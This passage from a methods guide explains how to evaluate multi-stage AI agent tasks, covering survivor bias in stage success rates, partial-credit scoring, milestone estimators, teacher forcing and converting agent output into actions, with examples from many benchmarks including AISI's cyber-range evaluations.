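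Real samples are often smaller. In the indoor–outdoor navigation test by Shu and colleagues, 33 missions reached the final object search and 7 passed it, which gives an interval of 11% to 38% for the pass rate. In HospitalBench, two runs reached the last sub-task and both passed it, which gives an interval of 34% to 100%.

An evaluator can plan for runs that end early by starting more runs. Estimating a stage 4 success rate near 75% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 72 runs that reach stage 4. If only 36% of runs get that far, the evaluator needs to start about 200 (72 ÷ 0.36).

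### Which stage did the run fail at?

All these calculations assume that each failure belongs to a known stage. This is straightforward if the run stops after a failed stage, but if it continues, someone has to decide which of its mistakes counts as the failure.

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from FeatureArc's) gave eight coding agents control of simulated robots. In the Standard setting, an agent has only the robot's sensors and usually can't reset the scene. In the Privileged setting, it can read the simulator's full state and reset without limit. A test is one task in one setting, and each agent had one attempt at each test. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the 456 hard Standard tests.

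The team divided 427 of the hard tasks into stages, each of which is a change in the world. To put a tomato into a closed fridge, for example, the robot has to open the fridge, put the tomato inside and close the fridge. The failure stage is the one where something irreversible happened, such as a fall. If nothing irreversible happened, it is the stage of the earliest mistake the agent didn't correct. An attempt "reaches" a stage if it meets the stage's condition or fails there. An agent that drops the tomato before opening the fridge has therefore reached the second stage without passing the first, which can't happen at the repair desk.

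Of the stages that runs reached, 66% of those that change a material, such as wiping, failed, compared with 45% of those that move the robot's body, such as walking, and 20% of those that operate a mechanism, such as opening a door. These rates combine both settings. Each kind of stage occurs mostly with particular robots and task collections, so Wang and colleagues caution that the kind of stage may not cause the difference.

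Dividing an agent's failures by the number of stages it reached can considerably change how well it appears to perform. With GPT-6 Astra, the robot lost hold of an object in 5.6% of the stages it reached that require a grip, against 7.5% for the other seven agents, though the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Its grip looks weak if lost holds are instead counted as a proportion of all failures, where it has the highest figure of the eight agents, but it also reaches more stages that require a grip.

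The exam also provides a real example of survivor selection. Failure rates were higher in the Standard setting than in the Privileged setting, by 24 to 46 percentage points for types of stage that need precision, such as assembling parts, and by 1 to 20 points for coarser types. Some of that contrast could arise because different attempts reached the stages in each setting. When the team counted only stages that the same agent had reached on the same task in both settings, the increases were 25 points for precise stages and 15 for coarser ones, so precision still mattered but the contrast looks smaller.

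### Do agents fail at the same stage?

To find out whether some stages are hard for all agents, the team paired failed attempts by different agents on the same test and measured how often both failed at the same stage. If two agents fail at stage 2 and a third at stage 3, one of the three pairs matches, so the test's match rate is one third. For the three strongest agents, the match rate averaged 56% over 217 Standard tests, compared with 31% expected by chance. The team estimated the chance rate by drawing failure stages at random, based on how early or late these agents failed on other tasks, so this rate already accounts for a general tendency to fail early.

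In one test, a robot has to catch a thrown ball in a cup, toss it up and catch it again. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch but failed at the second in different ways.

In 65% of the 264 Standard tests with a single most common point of failure, that point was the first stage. This is weaker evidence that first stages are hard, because more runs reach the early stages. An agent with a constant 30% chance of failing at each of four stages would fail at the first in 30% of runs, the second in 21%, the third in 15% and the fourth in 10%. The 65% figure also includes the five weaker agents, which reached no stage in 44% to 64% of their failed Standard attempts on tasks with at least two stages, compared with 27% to 36% for the strongest three.

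All these results depend on labels written by language models. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled most of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the rest, and Sonnet reviewed every file. A labeller that tended to attribute failures to the same stage of a task would raise the 56% even if the agents' actual mistakes varied. The team also notes that Sol belongs to the same model family as GPT-6 Astra, which could bias comparisons between agents.

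### The first missing stage

*PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) uses a more mechanical rule to assign each failure to a step. Ly and Le tested three models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Their program reads the simulator's state and checks the required steps in a fixed order: approach the object, touch it, grasp it, keep hold of it, release it and put it in place. It assigns the failure to the first required step it didn't detect. Some failed episodes have no missing step, and Ly and Le label these unclassifiable.

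This rule follows the order of stages in the task rather than the order of events in the run, so it and the rule in *Embodied First Exam* can give different labels. If a robot drops the tomato out of reach while the fridge is still closed, the exam's rule assigns the failure to the tomato stage, where the mistake happened, while this rule assigns it to opening the fridge, the first missing stage. Both labels are defensible, but failure counts from benchmarks with different rules aren't comparable.

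Ly and Le call their attribution "behavioral rather than causal", meaning that it identifies the first missing step, which may not be where the error began. For example, a robot might grasp a mug badly, carry it safely and then knock it over while setting it down. The first missing step would be placement, although the bad grasp may have caused the failure. Finding the cause takes a different kind of experiment.

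They also warn against reading conditional rates as a comparison of ability, because each model's rate is based on a different set of episodes. Counting only episodes in which the robot grasped an object, all three models kept a stable hold 98.5% to 99.7% of the time, but their overall success rates were 97.4% for π0.5, 90.8% for UniVLA and 71.1% for OpenVLA.

The stage rates in PACE-Bench also don't multiply to give the overall rate, because a robot can fail one stage and still count in the score for a later one. To pass the grasp stage, a robot must take hold within 40 time steps of touching the object. A robot that takes longer fails that stage but still counts in the score for holding. Ly and Le handle censoring explicitly. Their program confirms an event only after several consecutive observations, so it may be unable to judge an event that happens just before an episode ends. They remove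 such cases from the denominator instead of counting them as failures.

To compare two models without the survivor problem, Ly and Le start both from the same 380 situations and look at the episodes that only one of them completed. Let Wₖ be the number in which the better model succeeded and the other failed at stage k, and Lₖ the number in which the better model failed at stage k and the other succeeded. The contribution of stage k to the gap in success rates is

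Aₖ = (Wₖ − Lₖ) ÷ 380

These contributions add up to the whole gap when all stages and the unclassifiable group are included. UniVLA completed 75 more episodes than OpenVLA, and failures before or during the grasp account for 60% of that lead, a net 45 episodes. π0.5 completed 25 more than UniVLA, and placement accounts for the largest classified share of that lead, 36%, but that is a net 9 episodes, a weak basis for deciding what to fix. The denominator includes every episode, even those that ended early, so a model can't improve its result by reaching a stage only in easy cases.

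### Partial credit

Many benchmarks combine the stages into one score by giving partial credit. If Pₖ is the share of all runs that pass stage k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1, the average score is

S = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

With equal weights, the repair-desk agent scores 56%, which is its 2.25 stages divided by four. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it scores 45%. With all the weight on the last stage, it scores 27%, which is the end-to-end rate. The runs are the same in each case, so the scores differ only because of how much the evaluator thinks each stage should count. Equal weights also reflect a judgment, since they count finding the customer's record as much as ordering the correct part.

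A bonus for completion is another option. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, used the formula

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. If the four repair-desk stages carry equal points, a run that passes three of them scores 0.375, and passing the last raises the score to 1. The agent averages 0.5 × 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 42%. The earlier example of an agent that also averages 56% but never finishes a run would get 28%, so the bonus separates the two.

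Under a stop rule, the bonus is another set of weights, with one eighth for each of the first three stages and five eighths for the last. It therefore also produces ties. An agent that passes three stages in every run but never finishes is useless to anyone who needs finished repairs, yet it scores 37.5%, the same as an agent that finishes 37.5% of its runs and fails stage 1 in all the others.

### Average progress on The Last Ones

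AISI's results on The Last Ones show the same problem at a larger scale. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues give equal partial credit for each step, so a run's score is the proportion of steps completed. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

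In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) and became the first model to finish all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reported that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average of 22 describes a typical Mythos Preview run poorly, because the three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed and the other seven averaged about 18. Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three finished runs.

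Average progress was still useful before then, because every earlier model had a completion rate of zero. But an average can also hide the fact that a model finished some runs. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models in July, reaching step 17 on average while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's average was only one step higher than Opus 4.6's in AISI's April results, but Kimi K3 finished one run in ten.

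Completion counts are also imprecise when there are only ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The 95% intervals are 31% to 83% for the newer version and 11% to 60% for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement. The same post reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, whereas the news site The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10, a difference of one run that changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

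A step count also doesn't explain why a run stalls. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that GLM-5.2 might have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it lacked the skill for that step, it might still do well on later steps it never reached, but if it couldn't sustain a long plan, it would probably do poorly on those too.

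Neither average progress nor completion rate can distinguish between models that finish every run. On the harder Zero Energy test in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would both score 100% on either measure if the interrupted run were excluded. AISI had given the Zero Energy network stronger security than The Last Ones and had not planted a way in. The two models still differed in time and cost. According to Constantin, the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

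## Can each stage be tested from a correct starting point?

An evaluator can test a stage that most of an agent's runs never reach by starting the agent there, with the earlier stages already completed correctly. The evaluator repeats this many times to measure the agent's pass rate on that stage, and does the same for every other stage. The evaluator can then multiply the pass rates to estimate how often the agent would finish the whole task.

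The first part of this method gives direct evidence of an agent's skill at a stage, because the agent attempts that stage in every case. The multiplication needs stronger assumptions, and experiments have shown that its result can be too high or too low.

### What the evaluator has to restore

A prepared starting state has to include the files, the rest of the simulated world (such as orders and calendar entries), the conversation so far and any notes the agent keeps. At the repair desk, for example, the diagnosis from stage 2 exists only as a sentence in the agent's output. An agent that starts stage 3 with the correct customer database but an empty conversation doesn't know which part to order. It would have to repeat stage 2, and the evaluator might then blame a wrong diagnosis on stage 3. The parts of the prepared state also have to agree with one another. If the notes mention an order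 that isn't in the ordering system, the agent has an extra problem to solve.

The remaining budget matters too. When Højmark and colleagues tested this method in 2024, they saved the number of messages the agent had left as well as the text of its run. An agent that used many messages on one stage therefore had fewer for the next, as it would in a full run.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a working version of this mechanism for agents that operate desktop and web software. When an agent passes a milestone, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace and the agent's context, which covers the work done, useful findings and remaining goals. Later attempts restore both. In the report's example, an agent has to update a business record, prepare a report and export it as a PDF with searchable text. Three attempts start from the checkpoint after the second milestone, so none has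 to redo the record or the report. One exports the pages as images, one exports only a single page, and one succeeds. A final check covers the whole task in case a later stage has damaged earlier work.

NorthCUA uses these checkpoints to collect training data, so it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. To measure a success rate, an evaluator would instead fix the number of attempts in advance and count the failures.

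### Human-written and saved states

A person can create the prepared state by doing the earlier stages, or the evaluator can save it from a run in which the agent passed them. (HospitalBench's isolated reruns use states saved by a scripted robot.) A human-written state is available even if no agent has reached the stage, and every agent can start from the same one. But it may be tidier than the agent's own work, or written in a style the model doesn't usually produce.

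A state saved from the agent's own run includes the clutter the agent would face in practice, such as a first diagnosis it later withdrew. But such a state exists only if some run has reached the stage being tested. If only a few runs have, the evaluator will start many attempts from the same few states, which may be unusually good or bad.

### The milestone estimator

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using prepared states to estimate success rates on tasks that agents rarely complete. Højmark and colleagues describe their estimator in a slightly simplified form:

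P(task) ≈ P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₁) is the chance of passing the first milestone, and P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second from a state where the agent has already passed the first. This is the product rule again, except that each rate now comes from its own set of attempts, which can be as large as the evaluator's resources allow.

Testing each stage from a correct starting point helps most when success is rare. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one time in 20, so that it finishes one run in 400. In 100 ordinary runs, the evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and only about five runs will reach the second stage. If the evaluator instead gives the agent 100 attempts at each stage, about five should pass at each, and multiplying the pass rates (0.05 × 0.05) gives the correct success rate of 0.25%.

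The gain shows up in the variance, which measures how much an estimate would change from one experiment to the next. With N ordinary runs and a true success rate p, the variance is

p(1 − p) ÷ N

With N attempts at each stage and stage rates p₁ to pₙ, it is approximately

p² × [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] ÷ N

Højmark and colleagues prove that the second expression is never larger than the first. Their formula omits some small terms, but the result still holds with those terms included. In the one-in-400 example, the standard error (the square root of the variance) falls from 0.50 to about 0.16 percentage points.

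The comparison slightly favors the milestone method, because N attempts at every stage take more work than N runs that stop at their first failure. In the example, the milestone method takes 200 stage attempts and the ordinary runs take about 105. With equal work, the milestone method's variance is still about one-fifth that of ordinary runs. At the repair desk, where the agent finishes 27% of its runs, the milestone method has almost no advantage. A hundred attempts at each of the four stages give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while the same amount of work on ordinary runs gives 3.8.

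Low variance only means that repeated estimates would be close together. For the estimates to be close to the true rate, every successful run must pass every milestone in the prescribed order, and the prepared states must resemble the ones the agent reaches by itself.

### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues tested the estimator on ten short tasks with two to eight milestones each. In one, the agent had to find its way through a series of folders by solving a puzzle in each. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for the easier ones, and both models are now long out of date. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which favours the method.

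The team ran each task 100 times from the beginning and also made 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone. Agents submitted intermediate answers as they went, so the team could grade the same full runs in two ways. Strict grading required every intermediate answer and the final answer to be correct and in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer.

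| Task | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
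| Double then double | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the estimates averaged 44% across the ten tasks, close to the 46% for the full runs, and the full-run rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. Under outcome grading, the full runs averaged 58%, and the full-run rate was above the interval on seven tasks.

Two of those seven misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are weak evidence because the rates were less than two percentage points above their intervals, and chance could move a rate by that much in 100 runs. However, outcome grading gave a higher rate than the estimate on all ten tasks, and the gaps of 35 to 40 points on the freon and scavenger-hunt tasks are much too large to be chance.

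The one miss under strict grading, on the agent-script task, is also weak evidence. The full-run rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.1%, as estimated, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one success. The task is more useful for showing the risk of relying on saved states. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor, so every attempt at the second milestone began from one of seven bad starting points. When the team started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

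### Why the estimates were too low

An agent can succeed by passing every milestone in order or in some other way:

P(success) = P(success with every milestone in order) + P(success in any other way)

The estimator covers only the first term. In the scavenger hunt, 79 full runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The other 33 still count as successes if only the final answer matters. Across all ten tasks, 121 of the 582 successful runs (21%) reached the right final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order.

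Some tasks, such as fixing the bugs in a large codebase, can be done in more than one order. Agents can also skip a step, guess its result or take a route the designers didn't foresee. In one of the team's maths problems, the model worked in marathons per hour, but the milestone was in kilometres per hour. At the repair desk, an agent might never name the fault but still find the right pump through a recall notice for that model of dishwasher. Part of the 21% may also be a reporting problem, because an agent that did a step correctly but forgot to submit the result would fail strict grading.

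This bias comes from leaving out successful runs, so it doesn't depend on the age of the models. A more capable agent may be able to complete the task in more ways that skip a milestone. The method suits tasks with only one plausible route, such as installing a program before using it to create a file. For other tasks, it estimates how often an agent succeeds by the evaluator's route. That estimate is a minimum for the agent's overall success rate only if the individual stage rates are accurate.

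### When a prepared state is too easy

The stage rates can themselves be too high if the prepared states are better than the ones agents reach. Suppose that half of the repair-desk runs that pass stage 2 name the exact model of pump, while the other half say only that "the drain pump" has seized. Both pass the check. The agent then orders the right part 80% of the time after the exact diagnosis and 20% of the time after the vague one, which gives the 50% in the original table. An evaluator who writes the prepared state by hand will probably include the model number. Stage 3 then has a success rate of 80%, and the product is

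0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 43%

although the agent finishes only 27% of its runs. A clean state can also help by giving the agent a shorter conversation, a full budget or no earlier mistakes to be confused by. This may be part of the reason that the separate navigation episodes by Shu and colleagues gave a higher product than their full missions.

A mix of easy and hard cases can instead make the product too low. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard cases, the agent would pass each stage half the time if it attempted both in every case. The product is 25%, but the agent finishes 37% of full runs. The evaluator can avoid this error by multiplying within each group before averaging. The easy cases give 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the hard ones 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which average to 37%.

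### Isolated stages and full runs on simulated instruments

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LabOSBench*, tested agents on full workflows and on isolated subtasks, using browser simulations of eight scientific instruments. Each workflow has 8 to 20 subtasks, such as loading a sample or setting the angles of a scan. In the isolated tests, the simulator starts in the correct state for the subtask, and the agent has up to 50 steps to complete it. GPT-5.5 had two tries at each isolated subtask and ten full runs of each workflow.

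The agent scored 73% on the isolated subtasks but finished only 26% of the complete workflows. Zou and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate severely in complete workflows. The two averages can't show this, because an agent must pass every subtask to finish a workflow. An agent with a 73% chance of passing each of 12 subtasks would finish only about 2% of its workflows, even if no mistake affected a later step.

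A fairer comparison multiplies the isolated success rates within each workflow.

| Workflow | Subtasks | Product of isolated rates | Full runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-dispersive spectroscopy | 8 | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe tomography | 12 | 25% | 80% |
| X-ray diffraction | 8 | 0% | 60% |
| Each of the other five | 10–20 | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, clean states seem to make the agent look better, but two tries per subtask are too few to tell. If the agent's stage success rates multiplied to 70%, it would still pass all 16 isolated tries 49% of the time (0.7²).

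On the X-ray task, GPT-5.5 failed both isolated tries at each of three subtasks, which were selecting a specimen, setting the angles and starting the scan. Yet it must have done all three in the six full runs it finished. Chance is a poor explanation, because even with a 60% chance of success on each try, all six would fail only about 0.4% of the time. The prepared state can't be the whole explanation either, because selecting a specimen is the first subtask and there is no earlier work to restore. The instruction or the success check may have worked differently in isolation. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should inspect the isolated test before drawing conclusions about the agent.

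### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues proposed another method, expert best-of-N, for tasks where the agent can't get past a milestone even from a prepared state. A human expert helps the agent at every step, and the evaluator then tries to subtract the value of that help.

Each time the agent has to act, the model generates N possible completions. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and the expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the estimate is multiplied by

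1 ÷ (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first completion, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to 1 over an infinite list, so they can be used as a probability distribution over the expert's choices. An expert who chooses the i-th completion has supplied log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is one bit for the first completion.

The main problem is that one bit, which halves the estimate even when the expert accepts the model's most probable completion and the agent may have needed no help. An agent that could finish a repair-desk run with eight correct messages and no help would have an estimated success rate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

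Højmark and colleagues found almost exactly this on their simplest task, in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. For each of the ten tasks, the team did three expert-guided runs with 16 completions per step. The estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true rates. The highest estimate was 13.8%, for a task the agent completed 76% of the time. The team left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

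Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for studying rare events, shows what the factor should be. An evaluator can sample from a process that makes success more common, as long as they weight each result by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the new one. If nearly all completions at a step would make progress, the expert has hardly changed anything and the weight should be close to 1, but the factor in expert best-of-N can never exceed 1/2.

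A different conversion from bits to probabilities wouldn't solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds to the bit count without making the task noticeably harder. With enough of them, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so no formula based on bits alone can give the right success rate for both. The method can still show that a model is capable of a rare action when an expert picks it out, but not how often the model would take it unaided.

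### Correcting the history after each turn

Evaluators can also repair the agent's history by putting the correct answer in it after each turn, whatever the agent wrote. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

*TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents choose software tools, uses teacher forcing for its main tests. After each choice, the correct tool call goes into the history, so a mistake at one step can't affect the next. In a second, "free-running" setting, the agent's own calls and reasoning carry forward. Comparing scores from the two settings gives an idea of how much an agent's earlier output affects its later work.

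Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with nine models in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. Each model played the controller in a 36-turn conversation transcribed from a real flight. In one condition, the model's own replies stayed in the history, and in the other, the real controller's words replaced them. The main score was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a reply matches the real controller's words and their order.

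The correct history raised the average score across five prompts by only 0.010, which could easily be chance. It made no difference with the simplest prompt. With the longest and most restrictive prompt, it helped all nine models, and the average rose from 0.159 to 0.224 when the prompt also included a transcript from another flight. Under that prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" turn after turn. In one example, a model missed a required handoff to another control facility but gave the correct instruction when it had the correct history.

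Part of the gain may have arisen because the pilot's lines were fixed. The pilot kept responding to the real controller, whatever the model had said, so after a wrong reply the model's own history no longer made sense as a conversation, while the corrected history still did.

The correct history also lowered the average score for freedom from invented facts, from 2.9 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. The real controller's messages contained wind speeds and pressure readings, and models that had seen them began to make up similar details. A correct history can therefore change the agent's style as well as remove its mistakes, and the change in style can help or hurt.

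Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAssistBench*, found a similar effect in models that watch video and help a user with a task, such as following a recipe. They ran a teacher-forcing test on the open-source models, replacing all earlier replies with correct answers. This improved some scores, but often only slightly. The models quickly copied the short format of the correct answers but failed to connect those answers with what was happening in the video.

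These small gains don't show that early mistakes are harmless. The benchmark's videos are fixed, so the user in the video takes the correct next step even if the model has just given bad advice. Even in the ordinary test, then, the model's mistakes don't change what happens in the video, and teacher forcing corrects only the conversation. At the repair desk, a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong order, which would still be in the system after the evaluator corrected the conversation.

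Replacing the whole history also doesn't show which part mattered. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one earlier reply at a time and then replays the user's recorded messages. Among selected conversations where performance had worsened, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement helped, but most replacements made no difference. A single bad reply may therefore account for much of the benefit of correcting all of them.

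### Supplying the correct result of each stage

Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues at Hitachi (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, also supplied correct intermediate results but graded only the final answer. They used ten customer questions about Hitachi's JP1 software that had been too hard for its service desk. They divided the work into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion and writing the answer.

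Each model answered the questions in three settings: without help, with the correct facts in its prompt, and with the correct conclusions in its prompt. If the correct facts raise the score, the model had trouble recalling them. A further rise with the correct conclusions points to trouble with reasoning, and any remaining shortfall points to trouble with writing. A model that skips a stage still gets credit for a correct answer, so this approach avoids the main bias of the milestone estimator.

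The team had trained one model, Qwen2.5-72B, further on JP1 manuals. Without help, this version was correct 39% of the time, about as often as the original version with the correct facts in its prompt, so the extra training had largely solved the recall problem. Giving the further-trained model the correct conclusions raised its score significantly, but not to 100%, so both reasoning and writing still caused failures. GPT-4o scored over 90% when given the correct conclusions.

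That last figure overstates how easy writing is. In a pilot, an older GPT-4 model answered only seven of the ten questions correctly when given the conclusions. The other three required specialist reasoning as well as facts, so Tsunokake and colleagues added guidance, such as how to build a plausible explanation and what to emphasise. For those questions, the model received part of the next stage's work as well as the previous stage's result.

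The sample is also small. Each model answered the same ten questions ten times in each setting, which provides less information than answering 100 different questions once. One question that a model always got wrong would lower its score by ten percentage points.

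## How is an agent's output turned into an action?

Suppose at stage 3 of the repair-desk task, the agent has the correct diagnosis, a seized drain pump, and writes, "I would probably order the pump, unless the valve is cheaper." It hasn't looked up either price. The pump is the right part, but it isn't clear whether the agent is ordering anything. Whether the run passes the stage depends on how the evaluator turns this sentence into an action. Four methods are common.

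| Route | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|
| Structured tool call | The reply contains no call, so nothing is ordered. |
| Fixed parsing rules | A rule that takes the first part named orders the pump. A rule that takes the last one orders the valve. |
| Language model that extracts the action | The model returns "order pump" and drops the condition, or reports that the reply is ambiguous. |
| Language model that also simulates the result | The model may compare the prices itself and announce that the cheaper part is on its way. |

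### Structured calls and fixed rules

In a structured tool call, the agent fills in named fields, such as a tool and a part number. A program checks them against a schema, which lists the fields and the kinds of value each can hold. If the interface accepts only calls, the agent has to choose a specific action, such as ordering the pump or looking up the two prices first, so the evaluator doesn't have to interpret its output.

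A call can fit the required schema and still request the wrong action. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open-weight models on 300 restaurant orders. Every output from the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, fitted the schema, but only 81% to 83% matched the customer's order exactly. The scoring was strict, and even leaving out a default size counted as an error. When a customer wanted "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", another model put avocado in both. In an evaluation, a valid but incorrect order is the agent's error, because the agent wrote the order.

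The interface also affects what agents do when they are unsure. According to *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents often produced invalid actions when they had to write out the whole action, and did so far less often when they chose from a numbered list. But with the list, uncertain agents tended to choose arbitrarily, and in the log an arbitrary choice looks like any other valid action. A list for the repair desk should include looking up a price and asking the customer a question, so that an unsure agent can get more information instead of guessing.

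Fixed parsing rules let the agent write more freely. A program searches the text for a pattern, such as a line beginning with "ACTION:". The same text always gives the same action, which makes the rules easy to audit, but the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) generated one set of answers to 1,319 school maths problems and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4% accuracy, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%, and searching for looser phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

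Some parsers try several rules in turn. The parser in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), which reads routes through a grid, first looks for a labelled answer and, as a last resort, takes every move named anywhere in the response. At the repair desk, a last-resort rule like this would order both the pump and the valve if the response mentioned both.

### Language models as extractors and simulators

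A language model can convert an agent's output into an action even when no rule anticipated the phrasing. In the simulation framework *Shachi* (2025), the agent reasons and states its action in plain text, and a second model converts the text into the required format. The framework separates these steps because of earlier evidence that rigid output formats can worsen a model's reasoning.

An extractor could keep the action in the pump reply but drop the "unless". In *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026), models had to extract planned actions from clinical notes, along with any conditions attached to them. They got the condition right for about 66% of the plans they found and left it out of most of the rest. They omitted details much more often than they invented them.

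In the fourth route, a language model also decides what happens next. This suits tasks whose outcomes an ordinary program couldn't compute. In the contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), agents could attempt any action they could describe, and a "Game Master" determined the effects. But if the simulator compares the two prices for the agent, it has done part of stage 3 itself. To try to prevent this, the prompt in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tells the simulator not to help the agent and to reproduce the errors that would occur in the real environment.

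The simulator can also get the result wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the new state. The models were right at least 99% of the time when the state should stay the same, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it should change. The low figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because the match had to be exact and some fields, such as timestamps, can't be predicted without running the code. The models also ran without extended reasoning.

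More worryingly, an agent often couldn't detect these errors from the feedback. When an action should have changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right feedback in 50% to 64% of cases. At the repair desk, the agent might read "pump ordered" when the order had never reached the order table, and would then fail stage 3 because of the simulator's error. Simulated tools aren't always this damaging. In *Gecko* (2026), a judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. Ordinary software is still the safer choice where it can execute the action.

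### What a sound extractor does

If the agent has to answer in free text, the evaluator can limit the extractor to reporting what the agent committed to. The extractor is given the agent's message and the actions allowed at that point, and returns one of those actions, "no action", or "ambiguous", with a supporting quotation.

| Agent's message | Extractor's output | Supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|
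| "Please order the drain pump." | Order pump | "order the drain pump" |
| "I would probably order the pump, unless the valve is cheaper." | Ambiguous | "unless the valve is cheaper" |
| "The drain pump has seized." | No action | None |
| "The pump has seized, so order a drain hose." | Order hose | "order a drain hose" |

In the last row, the agent's reasoning points to a pump, but the extractor still returns the hose. Correcting the order would hide the mistake that stage 3 is supposed to detect. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read text in images, similarly instructs its extractor not to infer missing answers or correct the model's reasoning.

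The extractor also shouldn't be given the right answer. If it's told that the pump is correct, it may read the hedged reply as a decision to order one, but read the same reply as undecided if told that the valve is correct. The quotation makes the extractor's choices easier to check, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the message and a person can quickly see whether they support the action. If the agent asks for something that isn't on the list, such as a refund, the extractor should return "no action" and record the request instead of choosing the nearest allowed action.

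### Generous and strict extractors

Of the 72 repair-desk runs that reach stage 3, 36 pass. Suppose that in 12 of the 36 failures, the agent wrote a hedged reply like the one about the pump. An extractor that treats every such reply as an order for the right part would raise the pass rate from 50% to 67% with no change in what the agent wrote.

Suppose that in 9 of the 36 successful runs, the order was clear but lacked a closing bracket. A strict extractor that rejects those orders lowers the pass rate to 38%. In an example from *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025), an agent wrote the position of a click as "[19,60)", ending with a round bracket instead of a square one. The parser rejected it, although the agent may have picked the right spot.

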